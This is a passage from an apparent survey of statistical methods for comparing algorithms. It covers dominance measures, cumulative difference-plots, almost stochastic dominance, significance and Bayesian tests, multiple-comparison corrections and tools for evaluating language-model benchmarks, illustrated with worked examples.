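Strict dominance gives only a yes-or-no answer, so Arza and colleagues looked for measures of how strongly one algorithm tends to score lower than another. One is the probability that a random run of algorithm A scores lower than a random run of algorithm B. It is 0.5 when the algorithms are identical.

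Suppose three runs of A score 1, 4 and 5, and three runs of B score 2, 3 and 6, where lower is better. The estimate is the share of the nine possible pairings that A wins, with a tie counting as half a win. A's 1 beats all three of B's scores, and its 4 and 5 each beat only the 6, so A wins five pairings and the estimate is 5/9, or about 0.56. The Mann–Whitney test uses the same count.

If A dominates B, a randomly drawn result from A beats one from B with probability above 0.5, but not necessarily close to 1. For example, if lower results are better and the two distributions are normal with the same spread and slightly different means, the one with the lower mean dominates but wins only slightly more than half of the pairings. However, a probability above 0.5 doesn't by itself imply dominance.

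The probability of winning can also fail to rank three algorithms. If the scores, where lower is better, are 2, 4 and 9 for A, 1, 6 and 8 for B, and 3, 5 and 7 for C, then A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, each in five of the nine pairings. Dominance cannot form such a cycle.

### The dominance rate

The other measure, which Arza and colleagues introduced, is the dominance rate. It is based on the share of A's runs that fall where A's curve is higher, minus the share of B's runs that fall where B's curve is higher. Halving this difference and adding 0.5 gives a rate from 0 to 1. The calculation ignores any range where the two curves coincide. The rate is 1 exactly when A dominates B, and 0 exactly when B dominates A.

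To estimate it, sort all the runs together and track how many of each algorithm's runs have appeared so far.

| Score | Algorithm | Share of A's runs so far | Share of B's runs so far | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/3 | 0 | +1/3 |
| 2 | B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| 4 | A | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 1 | 2/3 | +1/3 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The difference rises from zero to 1/3 and returns to zero over the first two scores, is below zero over the next two, and is above zero over the last two. A is ahead for four of the six steps, so the estimated dominance rate is 2/3.

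This estimate can be very misleading when the algorithms are similar. If A and B are identical, every order of the six scores is equally likely, and the estimated dominance rate is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 with probability 1/4 each. More runs do not help, because by the Chung–Feller theorem on random walks, n runs of each algorithm give the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1 with equal probability. Even with 1,000 runs of each, there is a 10% chance that the estimate will be above 0.9. The estimated probability that A beats B does not have this problem, because it settles near 0.5 with more runs.

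### Why no measure has both properties

Arza and colleagues list eight properties that a measure of this kind should have, and prove that two of them are incompatible. One is that the measure equals 1 exactly when A dominates B and 0 exactly when B dominates A. The other, stability, requires that replacing a small share of B's runs, such as 10%, changes the measure by no more than that share.

Their counterexample has three steps:

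1. A's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and B's between 0.1 and 1. A dominates B, so the measure must be 1.
2. Now replace 10% of B's runs with scores spread evenly between −0.5 and 0. At any threshold between 0.1 and 1, the share of B's runs below it is now exactly the same as A's. At lower thresholds, down to −0.5, B's share is higher.
3. The new B therefore dominates A, so the measure must be 0. It has moved from 1 to 0, although a stable measure could have changed by at most 0.1.

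The dominance rate identifies dominance but isn't stable, because dominance depends on every threshold and a few unusually good runs can create or destroy it. The probability that A beats B is stable, falling only from 0.55 to 0.495 in the example, but it can't identify dominance. It is below 1 both in the first step, where A dominates, and in many cases where the curves cross.

Instability also affects the estimate. After the replacement in the counterexample, 90% of the runs of both algorithms fall in the range where the two curves coincide. In any sample, one curve will be slightly ahead there by chance, and the estimate counts that as a real lead, so it never converges to the true value of 0, however many runs there are. Arza and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating very small differences between the curves as zero. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this brings the estimate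 arbitrarily close to the true value. In their tests on six pairs of distributions, with 5,000 samples from each, all the estimates were accurate except the dominance rate for a pair whose curves mostly coincide.

### Reading the cumulative difference-plot

Because neither measure is enough alone, Arza and colleagues propose the cumulative difference-plot, a graph that contains both. Its horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1 and gives the position in the combined ranking of all runs, from best to worst. Its vertical axis gives the share of A's runs up to that position minus the share of B's. For the six scores above, the line joins the differences in the last column of the table, so it goes up to 1/3, down to −1/3, up to 1/3 and back to zero.

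The height at each position shows which algorithm has the better quantile there. A positive height at 0.5 means that A has the better median, because half of all the runs lie below that point, and if more than half of A's runs do, fewer than half of B's can. In the example, the height at 0.5 is −1/3, and B's median of 3 is better than A's median of 4. The left side of the plot compares each algorithm's best results, and the right side compares their worst.

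Both measures come from the same line. The probability that A beats B is 0.5 plus the area above zero minus the area below it. In the example, two triangles above zero and one below each have an area of 1/18, so the probability is 0.5 + 1/18 = 5/9. The dominance rate is the share of the horizontal axis where the line is above zero, leaving out any stretch where it is exactly zero. If A wins every pairing, the line rises straight to 1 at the middle and falls straight back to zero.

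A confidence band around the line shows how far the line could move in another sample. The software computes the band with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed runs, with replacement, and recalculates the curves each time. Where the band lies entirely above zero, the data support A's lead at that position. Where it includes zero, the sign of the difference is uncertain, which makes the dominance rate uncertain too. The band's upper and lower edges give upper and lower bounds for the rate, which are more informative than the single estimate.

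Arza and colleagues calculate the band separately at each position, and they expect some part of the true line to fall outside it. So a short stretch where the band barely excludes zero is weak evidence, especially if the reader found it by searching the whole plot.

### Ten thousand rejections without dominance

Arza and colleagues simulate two algorithms, A and B, to show what a significance test can miss. Lower scores are better. A's scores are normally distributed around 0.211, with a standard deviation of 0.002. B scores slightly worse, around 0.219, in 92.5% of its runs, but in the other 7.5% it scores around 0.049, far better than A ever does. Their cumulative distribution curves cross, so neither algorithm dominates the other.

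They drew 400 samples each of A and B and applied the Mann–Whitney test with a threshold of 0.005. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the test rejected its null hypothesis every time. They take the alternative hypothesis to be that A dominates B. Since A does not dominate B, they conclude that rejecting the null hypothesis isn't always evidence for the alternative.

The test correctly rejected its stated null hypothesis, that each algorithm is equally likely to beat the other. A beats B about 92% of the time, so the hypothesis is false. With 400 runs of each, the expected estimate of this probability is about 20 standard errors from 0.5. The error is to treat the rejection as proof of dominance, which is valid only if the researcher already knows that the curves don't cross.

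The misreading is easy to make because Mann and Whitney introduced their test in 1947 as a way to find out whether one variable is "stochastically larger" than another. The simulation is a good warning against that reading, but it isn't evidence that the test malfunctions. The test can correctly reject the null hypothesis 10,000 times without settling which algorithm to choose. Although B loses 92% of single comparisons, it has the better average, 0.206 against 0.211, and is the better choice for anyone who can repeat the run and keep the best result.

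The cumulative difference-plot for one such set of 400 samples shows the crossing. The line is below zero at positions up to about 0.05 and above zero almost everywhere else, so B has the better 5% quantile and A has the better median.

### PL-EDA against PL-GS

Arza and colleagues also reanalysed a real comparison. In 2020 Santucci and colleagues introduced PL-GS, an optimiser that uses gradients to search for the best order of a set of items. They compared it with PL-EDA, which repeatedly samples orders from a probability model and updates the model towards the better ones. They ran each 20 times on each of 50 instances of the linear ordering problem, a standard test for such methods. They scored each run by its relative distance from the best known solution, so lower is better, and counted a difference in median scores of at least 0.0001 as a win.

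On the instance N-t70n11xx, Santucci and colleagues recorded a tie because PL-EDA and PL-GS had the same median. When Arza and colleagues ran each optimiser 1,000 times on that instance, the medians were 0.00433 for PL-EDA and 0.00407 for PL-GS, which would count as a win for PL-GS. The Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.035.

With 1,000 runs of each algorithm, a p-value of 0.035 means that PL-GS won only about 52% or 53% of the pairings. A reader who saw only the p-value would conclude that PL-GS is better, without learning how small the difference is. With 20 runs, the test would have had about 6% power to detect a difference that small, so the original tie is unsurprising.

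The cumulative difference-plot shows where each optimiser is better:

| Part of the results | Better optimiser |
|---|---|
| Best 30% | PL-EDA |
| Median | PL-GS |
| 75% quantile | PL-GS |
| Worst 2% | PL-GS |

The dominance rate and the probability that either algorithm beats the other are both about 0.5. Two identical algorithms could give the same values, but the plot shows that these two differ.

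Arza and colleagues conclude that PL-EDA is "a much better algorithm" for someone who can repeat the run. About three runs are enough, because PL-EDA is better in the best 30% of results. If a user runs an optimiser k times and keeps the best result, the median of that result is at the 1 − 0.5^(1/k) quantile of a single run. That is the 29% quantile for two runs, the 21% quantile for three and the 7% quantile for ten. PL-GS is the better choice for someone who runs the optimiser only once and wants a good typical result, or who must avoid very bad results, although the evidence on the worst 2% comes from only about 20 runs of each algorithm.

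The difference may not matter, because both medians are within half a percent of the best known solution. The plot uses only the ranks of the scores, so it does not show the size of any difference. A reader needs the histogram or the quantiles to see how much better PL-EDA's best runs are.

### Limits of the plot

The first limit is the number of runs. Arza and colleagues recommend at least 100 runs of each algorithm, so that a comparison of the best or worst 1% rests on at least one run, but they admit that the number is arbitrary. Their own analysis used 1,000 runs because the difference was small, and they say that no method could have reached a meaningful conclusion with 20. That many runs is feasible for a fast optimiser, but usually not when each run trains a large language model.

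The method also assumes that all the runs are independent, so it can't use paired scores such as those for nbc and aode.

The plot doesn't give a single answer, so readers have to decide which part of the distribution matters, and they may reasonably disagree. This is appropriate when the curves cross, because the right choice then depends on the user, but it also lets a researcher pick whichever part suits them after seeing the results. A researcher can avoid this by naming the quantile that matters before running the experiment. Arza and colleagues recommend the plot only when neither algorithm dominates and the choice is in doubt. Otherwise, they suggest Bayesian analysis or a simple comparison of box plots.

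### Almost stochastic dominance

Other researchers have kept the single verdict but relaxed the definition of dominance, because no test can usefully establish the strict version. Del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017) recall in *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order* that the most powerful test of the null hypothesis "A does not dominate B" ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time.

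Dominance can depend on events too rare to observe. If an algorithm A dominates B, a copy of A with a one-in-a-billion chance of a disastrous score doesn't dominate B, but no realistic experiment could distinguish the copy from A. A test that seldom rejects the null hypothesis of non-dominance for the copy must therefore seldom reject it for A.

A simple relaxation would allow A's curve to be worse than B's by a small amount at any threshold. Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, reject this because A could then pass while being slightly worse everywhere. The index that del Barrio and colleagues propose instead measures how much of the total difference between two distributions goes against A. Write q_A(t) for A's quantile at t, such as its median at t = 0.5. With lower scores better, the index is

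ε(A, B) = ∫ (q_A(t) − q_B(t))² dt over all t where q_A(t) > q_B(t), divided by ∫ (q_A(t) − q_B(t))² dt over all t from 0 to 1

ε(A, B) is 0 if A dominates B and 1 if B dominates A, and ε(B, A) = 1 − ε(A, B). The denominator is the square of the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

If both algorithms have the same number of runs, the index can be calculated from their sorted scores alone. Suppose lower scores are better, and A scores 1, 4 and 5 while B scores 2, 3 and 6. Comparing the scores in order, A is better by 1, worse by 1 and better by 1. The squared differences add up to 3, and the pair where A is worse contributes 1, so the index is 1/3. A is therefore slightly closer to dominating B than B is to dominating A.

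The test works like an equivalence test, with a margin ε₀ that the researcher sets in advance. Its null hypothesis is that the index is ε₀ or higher, so rejecting it shows that A almost dominates B. A bootstrap gives the standard error, and the test rejects at the 0.05 threshold if the estimated index plus 1.645 standard errors is below ε₀. Researchers usually report this sum, which is an upper confidence bound for the true index.

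### How many runs it takes

Del Barrio and colleagues tested the method on two normal distributions whose true index was 0.01, with a margin of 0.05. One had a standard deviation of 1. The other had a better mean but a larger standard deviation, which made it slightly worse at one extreme. The table shows the share of 1,000 simulations in which the test correctly found almost dominance.

| Standard deviations | Difference between means | 100 runs of each | 1,000 runs | 5,000 runs |
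|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 0.139 | 1.3% | 10.1% | 48.8% |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.697 | 32.1% | 92.9% | 100% |
| 1 and 2 | 1.395 | 67.7% | 99.9% | 100% |

Similar algorithms are hard to compare with ordinary significance tests, and comparing their whole distributions also takes thousands of runs. The index becomes harder to estimate as the algorithms become more similar, because its denominator approaches zero. If they are identical, the index is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

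The test's error rate is only approximately right in small samples. When the true index was exactly at the margin, the test should have rejected 5% of the time, but with 100 runs of each algorithm it rejected 18% of the time in one setting and less than 1% in others.

### A test that always picks a winner

Dror and colleagues introduced this test to language-processing research. They reanalysed 510 comparisons that Reimers and Gurevych had made between neural networks that label the words in a sentence, for example as nouns or as names of people. The scores for each network came from many runs with different seeds and often different settings. Dror and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the better network.

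| Method | Comparisons with a winner |
|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney test, p ≤ 0.05 | 0.98% |
| Higher mean and lower standard deviation | 49.01% |
| Almost stochastic dominance | 100% |

They present the last figure as evidence of the test's power. But a method that always picks a winner will also pick one when the algorithms are identical, so it can't be limiting false positives to the 1% they specified.

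The index satisfies ε(B, A) = 1 − ε(A, B). Its upper bound doesn't, because it adds the margin of error to the estimate in both directions, but they assume that it does. Suppose the estimated index for A over B is 0.45, with a standard error of 0.1. At the 0.05 threshold, the upper bound is about 0.61 for A over B and about 0.71 for B over A. Neither is below 0.5, so the data don't establish a winner. Under their assumption, the bound for B over A would be 1 − 0.61 = 0.39, and B would win although the data slightly favour A.

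Their check on false positives gives a better idea of the test's accuracy. They took 255 sets of scores, added a little random noise to each and compared the noisy version with the original, 100 times per set. Neither version was truly better, and the average value was 0.502, as it should be. They suggest naming a winner only if the value is below 0.4 or above 0.6, and report a false positive rate below 5%. But 95% of the values lay between 0.396 and 0.631, so at least 5% fell outside 0.4 to 0.6. When they made one version slightly better, more than 99% of the values were below 0.4, so the test seldom missed the difference in samples of this size.

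Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), whose software package *deep-significance* includes the almost-dominance test, recommend a stricter limit of 0.2. They compared the test with five common significance tests, including the t-test, on samples from four shapes of distribution. When both samples came from the same distribution, the other tests wrongly reported a difference about 5% of the time. The almost-dominance test did so as often or less often, and its rate fell as the samples grew, but it missed more real differences. They consider this a good tradeoff for empirical research, though it makes the test poorly suited to comparing two similar algorithms. They also warn that several steps of the calculation are exact only for infinitely large samples.

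### Squared differences and rare failures

The index squares the differences between quantiles, so a few very bad runs can outweigh everything else. This happens in one comparison by Dror and colleagues, between the optimisers Adam and RMSprop on a task scored by the percentage of words labelled correctly.

| | Adam | RMSprop |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scores | 3,898 | 1,822 |
| Mean | 92.2 | 91.9 |
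| Median | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Best | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| Worst | 17.5 | 14.2 |
| Standard deviation | 6.0 | 9.2 |

The Mann–Whitney test gave a p-value of 0.46. The almost-dominance test gave an upper bound of 0.016, so Adam came very close to dominating RMSprop, although RMSprop had the better median and best run. RMSprop's lead in typical runs is a fraction of a point, which is tiny when squared. Its wider spread comes mostly from runs that went badly wrong, and those runs account for nearly all of the total squared difference.

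This conclusion is useful to someone who will train the network once with untested settings. Most people try several settings and discard the failures, so the worst runs hardly matter to them. RMSprop may be the better choice for them, as PL-EDA was for people who could repeat their runs.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that A is better than B by 1 point at 99% of the quantiles and worse by 20 points at the remaining 1%. A's average is better by 0.79 points. But the squared differences in A's favour add up to 0.99 and those in B's favour to 4, so the index for B over A is 0.99/4.99, or just under 0.2. With enough runs, B would pass the test for almost dominating A, even at the strict limit of 0.2. A's failures would barely change the probability that A beats B, because that probability ignores the size of a loss.

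Measures based on ranks can hide rare but very bad results, while the almost-dominance index can hide differences among the other results. Reporting both measures along with the distributions themselves lets readers see what either measure alone could hide.

### Several algorithms and several measures

A fixed limit on the index works for two algorithms, but *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that when a researcher compares every pair in a large group, there may be no single limit that gives a consistent order. The paper therefore combines each model's indices against all the others into one number and ranks the models by it. This removes the need for a limit, but the order of two models can then depend on which others are in the study, as it can in Demšar's procedure. The theory is still developing. *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, by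 Müller and Wiesel, and *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, which concerns dominance over several measures at once, both appeared in July 2026.

Jansen and colleagues compare classifiers on several measures and several data sets at once. A classifier may be more accurate than another but worse at estimating probabilities, and the order may reverse on another data set. Researchers usually combine all the results into one number, such as an average rank. Jansen and colleagues argue against this because the outcome depends on how the results are combined. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements.

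Generalised stochastic dominance ranks one classifier at least as high as another if the first has at least as high an expected value under every reasonable way of valuing the results. Plain dominance allows any valuation in which a better result is never worth less. The generalised version also uses the size of the differences wherever a measure has a meaningful scale. This rules out some valuations, so it can rank more pairs of classifiers.

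Suppose A's accuracies on two data sets are 70% and 90%, and B's are 75% and 80%. Neither dominates the other, because A has both the best and the worst result. But if a gain of ten points is always worth at least as much as a gain of five, then going from 80% to 90% is worth at least as much as going from 70% to 75%. A therefore has at least as high an expected value under every valuation that meets this condition. With a single measure like this, the method amounts to comparing averages. It does more when some measures have a meaningful scale and others, such as ease of interpretation, only have an order.

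A parameter δ sets the smallest value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that any improvement must have. Raising δ excludes valuations that treat some improvements as almost worthless, so more pairs of classifiers become comparable, but this requires a stronger assumption about what users want. A computer can check dominance by solving linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

The data sets are only a sample, so Jansen and colleagues add a significance test that randomly reassigns the observed results between the two classifiers and recalculates the comparison. The method can still leave two classifiers unranked by design, because if reasonable users disagree about which they prefer, any ranking would favour one group over the other.

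## When is a significance test still worth running?

A significance test needs only the scores, a threshold and a plan for how many scores to collect. Every alternative needs something more. A Bayesian test needs a prior and usually a region of practical equivalence, an equivalence test needs a margin, an e-value needs a bet against the null hypothesis, and a comparison of whole distributions needs at least a hundred runs.

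### The case for keeping the tests

The best argument for significance tests is that they limit how many useless changes a team adopts over a long series of decisions. Suppose a team tries 200 changes to a training recipe, and none of them has any effect. If the team adopts every change that scores higher, it will adopt about 100. If it adopts only those that score significantly higher in a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold, it will adopt about five. This limit doesn't require anyone to agree on a prior or on the smallest difference that matters.

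The p-value depends on how the researcher planned to collect the data. Suppose A beats B on nine of 12 data sets, and the researcher tests only whether A is better. If the plan was to use 12 data sets, the p-value is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If the plan was to keep adding data sets until B had won three, the same results give 67/2,048, or 0.033. This matters little when a standard benchmark fixes the number of data sets in advance, but it matters a lot when researchers add runs until they get the result they want.

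A significance test is also enough when one algorithm clearly wins. Williams ran both a significance test and a Bayesian test with a region of practical equivalence on two real problems. One was to tell whether a given mouse was visible in each second of a cage video. The other was to tell a natural sentence that mixes two languages from a paired version with the switch between languages moved. The table shows four of the comparisons.

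| Comparison | p-value | First practically better | Equivalent | Second practically better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice: logistic regression, support vector machine | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mice: logistic regression, neural network | 0.38 | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| Danish–English: graph neural network, language model | 0.045 | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Turkish–English: graph neural network, language model | 0.0007 | 0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

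The significance test and the Bayesian test agree on the clear wins in the first and last rows, and both are inconclusive on logistic regression versus the neural network. They disagree only on Danish–English, where the p-value is just below 0.05. Correcting for the 11 language pairs tested lowers the threshold to 0.0045. The significance test then finds a difference only on Turkish–English, as the Bayesian test does.

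Neither method protects against an unfair comparison. Williams scored the mouse classifiers by the probability they gave to the correct answer, but a support vector machine's outputs are not reliable probabilities. After a standard adjustment to every classifier's outputs, logistic regression's overwhelming win disappeared and the Bayesian test became inconclusive. Both methods also need independent observations. The test set had 20,343 one-second examples, but neighbouring seconds of the same clip are very similar, so Williams averaged them into 176 observations, one for each mouse in each clip. Treating all 20,343 as independent could have made the p-value far too small and the posterior far too certain.

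### Should machine learning abandon them?

Benavoli and colleagues think machine learning should abandon significance tests, and point out that some other fields have banned them from publications. In 2019, Berrar and a co-author similarly advised against using the tests to compare classifiers over multiple data sets, though they accepted that the tests may have a place elsewhere.

Their main evidence is a simulation with four random forests. In one version the four were equally good. In the other, the experimenters reversed 30 of the 1,000 predictions that each of three forests made on each data set, which lowered each one's accuracy by at most three points. They used the Friedman test to check for any difference among the four and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

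With 50 data sets, only three of the 1,000 p-values fell between 0.003 and 0.03 when the forests differed, while about 27 would be expected in that range if they were equal. So a p-value of 0.01 was about nine times as likely when there was no difference. With 12 data sets, it was more likely when the forests differed, because 402 of the p-values then fell in that range.

This is a good argument against treating a p-value as a measure of evidence, but not against using the tests as a decision rule. With 50 data sets and a real difference, the average p-value was about 0.00002, so at least 993 of the 1,000 p-values must have been below 0.003. Someone who rejected whenever the p-value was 0.03 or less would have detected the difference almost every time and falsely claimed one in about 3% of the experiments where there was none. The nine-to-one figure also depends on the size of the difference,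 because a smaller difference would have put more p-values between 0.003 and 0.03.

Berrar's other objection is that benchmark data sets are not a random sample from any population, so a p-value calculated over them has no clear meaning. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues add that researchers often choose algorithms and settings for doing well on the benchmark, and don't collect new data sets afterwards. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues still report p-values, but only to describe how consistently two algorithms differ on that benchmark, not to predict results on new tasks. Berrar's objection is serious, but it applies equally to the Bayesian tests over many data sets, which also treat the data sets as a random sample from a population.

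### An interval instead of a verdict

A middle position is to keep the calculations behind the test but report a confidence interval for the difference. On the "anneal" data set, aode was 1.94 points more accurate than nbc, with a standard error of 0.55 points. The 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 3.0 points in aode's favour, and different users can read it in different ways:

- Someone for whom the two classifiers cost the same should choose aode, because the whole interval is on its side. The significance test gives the same answer.
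- Someone who would accept a slower classifier for half a point of accuracy should also choose aode, because the interval starts above half a point.
- Someone who needs a gain of two points can't decide yet, because two is inside the interval.
- Someone who needs four points should keep nbc, because the interval ends well below four.

The interval has to be for the difference between the two algorithms. Williams notes that the author checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, mainly covers error bars for each algorithm, which don't account for the pairing of results by data set. In the earlier example, A led B by 2, 1 and 2 points on three data sets of very different difficulty. Each algorithm's average has a standard error of about 10 points, so the error bars overlap almost completely. But the average difference is 1.7 points, with a standard error of 0.3.

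An interval also requires a confidence level, and 95% is only a convention. Berrar proposes the confidence curve, which shows the intervals for every level at once. The horizontal axis gives possible values of the true difference, and the curve's height at each value is the p-value for the null hypothesis that the true difference equals that value. The curve reaches 1 at the observed difference and falls on both sides. Its height at a difference of zero is the ordinary p-value, and the range of values where its height is at least 0.05 is the 95% confidence interval.

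The two comparisons have the same p-value, 0.62, with standard errors of 0.2 and 4 points. Their curves have the same height at zero, but the second is 20 times as wide, so a reader can see that its estimate is less precise.

Berrar also uses the area under the curve as a measure of precision. For a normally distributed estimate, this area is always about 1.6 standard errors, so it gives no information beyond the standard error. The curve depends on the same assumptions as the test behind it, and Berrar acknowledges that it is harder to interpret than a result of "significant" or "not significant". Fricke, a product manager at the statistics company JMP, describes an add-in that draws these curves from cross-validation results.

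### More than two algorithms

For three or more algorithms, Demšar's procedure tests each pair, A and B, by dividing the difference between their average ranks by √(m(m + 1)/(6n)), where m is the number of algorithms and n is the number of data sets. The result for A and B therefore depends on the other algorithms in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that the other algorithms can make the difference between A and B significant or non-significant.

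Suppose A beats B on 15 of 20 data sets. Their average ranks are 1.25 and 1.75, and the statistic is 0.5/√(6/120), or 2.24, which gives a p-value of 0.025. If we add an algorithm C that comes last on every data set, the ranks of A and B don't change, but the divisor grows to √(12/120). The statistic falls to 1.58 and the p-value rises to 0.11, even before correcting for the larger number of comparisons.

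Adding algorithms can also create a significant difference. Suppose a researcher's new algorithm, A, beats B on ten data sets and loses on ten, and the comparison includes three weaker variants of A that always rank just behind it. Where B wins, A is one rank behind. Where A wins, its variants come between the two, so B is four ranks behind. A's average lead is therefore (10 × 4 − 10 × 1)/20, or 1.5 ranks, and the statistic is 3.0. This is above 2.81, the corrected threshold for ten pairs, so A counts as significantly better than B although each won ten times. Many papers include weaker variants of their own method, so this could easily happen by accident.

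With real classifiers too, the result of a mean-ranks test between two of them can depend on which others are included. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili compared naive Bayes with hidden naive Bayes on 54 data sets, together with two other classifiers chosen from a group of five. The difference was significant for seven of the ten possible choices. The signed-rank test uses only the scores of the two classifiers being compared, so its p-value is 0.0002 in every case. The paper therefore recommends the signed-rank test or the sign test for each pair, with a correction for the number of pairs.

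Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue that correcting for multiple comparisons brings back part of the problem, because whether two algorithms differ significantly can again depend on which others are in the study. Researchers often use Holm's method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten pairs, it compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared five classifiers of time series, such as heartbeat recordings, on 108 data sets. The p-value for MultiROCKET against H-InceptionTime was 0.0149, the seventh smallest of the ten, so its threshold was 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the difference was not significant. If the study had included only those two and InceptionTime, the threshold would have been 0.05/2, or 0.025, and the difference would have been significant.

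They propose a matrix that compares each pair separately. Each cell contains the average difference in accuracy, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected p-value from the signed-rank test. This part of their matrix shows the row classifier's results against the column classifier:

| | H-InceptionTime | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET | +1.27 points; 60 wins, 12 ties, 36 losses; p = 0.015 | +1.60 points; 65, 9, 34; p = 0.0008 |
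| H-InceptionTime | | +0.33 points; 51, 21, 36; p = 0.049 |

Adding an algorithm to the study changes none of the matrix's existing cells. It also leaves the existing classifiers in the same order, because the matrix sorts them by average accuracy. Demšar's objection to averaging accuracies over unrelated data sets applies to this order. The p-values are also uncorrected, so among the 45 pairs formed by ten equally good algorithms, about two will differ significantly by chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues reply that an honest correction would also have to count every variant the researchers tried and discarded, which is not feasible. They are right, but a reader who searches a large matrix for bold cells should expect some of them to be false positives.

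### Guidance and software in 2026

Recent guides differ on which method should come first. Under the review's checklist, researchers settle the question, the measure of loss and the sources of variation before choosing a test. Williams recommends Bayesian estimation with a region of practical equivalence, and comparing one reference model with each of the others instead of testing every pair. When a measure has no natural units, Williams sets the region at a tenth of the standard deviation of the observed differences. Campbell and Gustafson object to such margins because they depend on the data.

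*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* keeps rank tests as the default but recommends reporting the p-value last, after the difference in natural units, the relative difference, the confidence interval and the conditions under which the result holds, in that order.

Software for evaluating language models still relies on significance tests, usually alongside intervals. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a system for evaluations with hundreds of thousands of examples. The system reports a bootstrap interval for every measure and recommends a test according to the type of score: McNemar's test for right-or-wrong answers, a paired t-test for normally distributed scores and the signed-rank test for other continuous scores. It checks for normality with a test that detects even unimportant deviations in large samples, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* warns.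 With so many examples, the system will therefore often recommend the signed-rank test, which doesn't test the average difference that most users want to know.

The *evalci* software by Chandrahas reports the difference, its 95% interval and a p-value together. In the MMLU ranking of nine language models that Chandrahas reanalysed, these are the three gaps, out of eight between neighbours, that were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs:

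| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 points |

Each of these gaps has a p-value of about 0.02 to 0.03 when tested alone, so all three fail only because of the correction. Their p-values are the three largest of the 36, so Holm's method compared the smallest of the three with 0.05/3, or about 0.017. That p-value was above the threshold, so the method stopped and the other two failed as well. All three have a corrected p-value of 0.065.

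Whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet is "significantly" better than GPT-4o depends partly on the scores of much weaker models, but the interval for the difference between the two does not. Treating the scores as unpaired, that interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 points, so the lead is probably real but could be negligible. Chandrahas adds that the published scores may come from different evaluation set-ups, which no statistical test can correct for.

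### Which method answers which question?

| What the user wants to know | Method | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally costly algorithms is better? | Significance test | A fixed number of runs, and enough of them to detect a difference that matters |
| How much better is it? | Confidence interval or confidence curve | The researcher reports it for every comparison, significant or not |
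| How likely is the gain to be large enough? | Bayesian test with a region of practical equivalence | A defensible prior, and a region chosen before seeing the results |
| Is the cheaper algorithm as good? | Equivalence or non-inferiority test | A margin fixed in advance, and usually more runs than a test for a difference of the same size |
| Is there enough evidence to stop running experiments? | E-value | A bet fixed before each new result, and some loss of power |
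| Which is better for the best of ten runs, or for avoiding disasters? | Comparison of whole distributions | At least about 100 independent runs of each |

Researchers who publish comparisons usually don't know which of these questions their readers will ask. An interval for each difference helps answer more of them than a statement of whether the difference is significant. Releasing the individual scores as well would let readers do their own analysis with another margin, prior or quantile.
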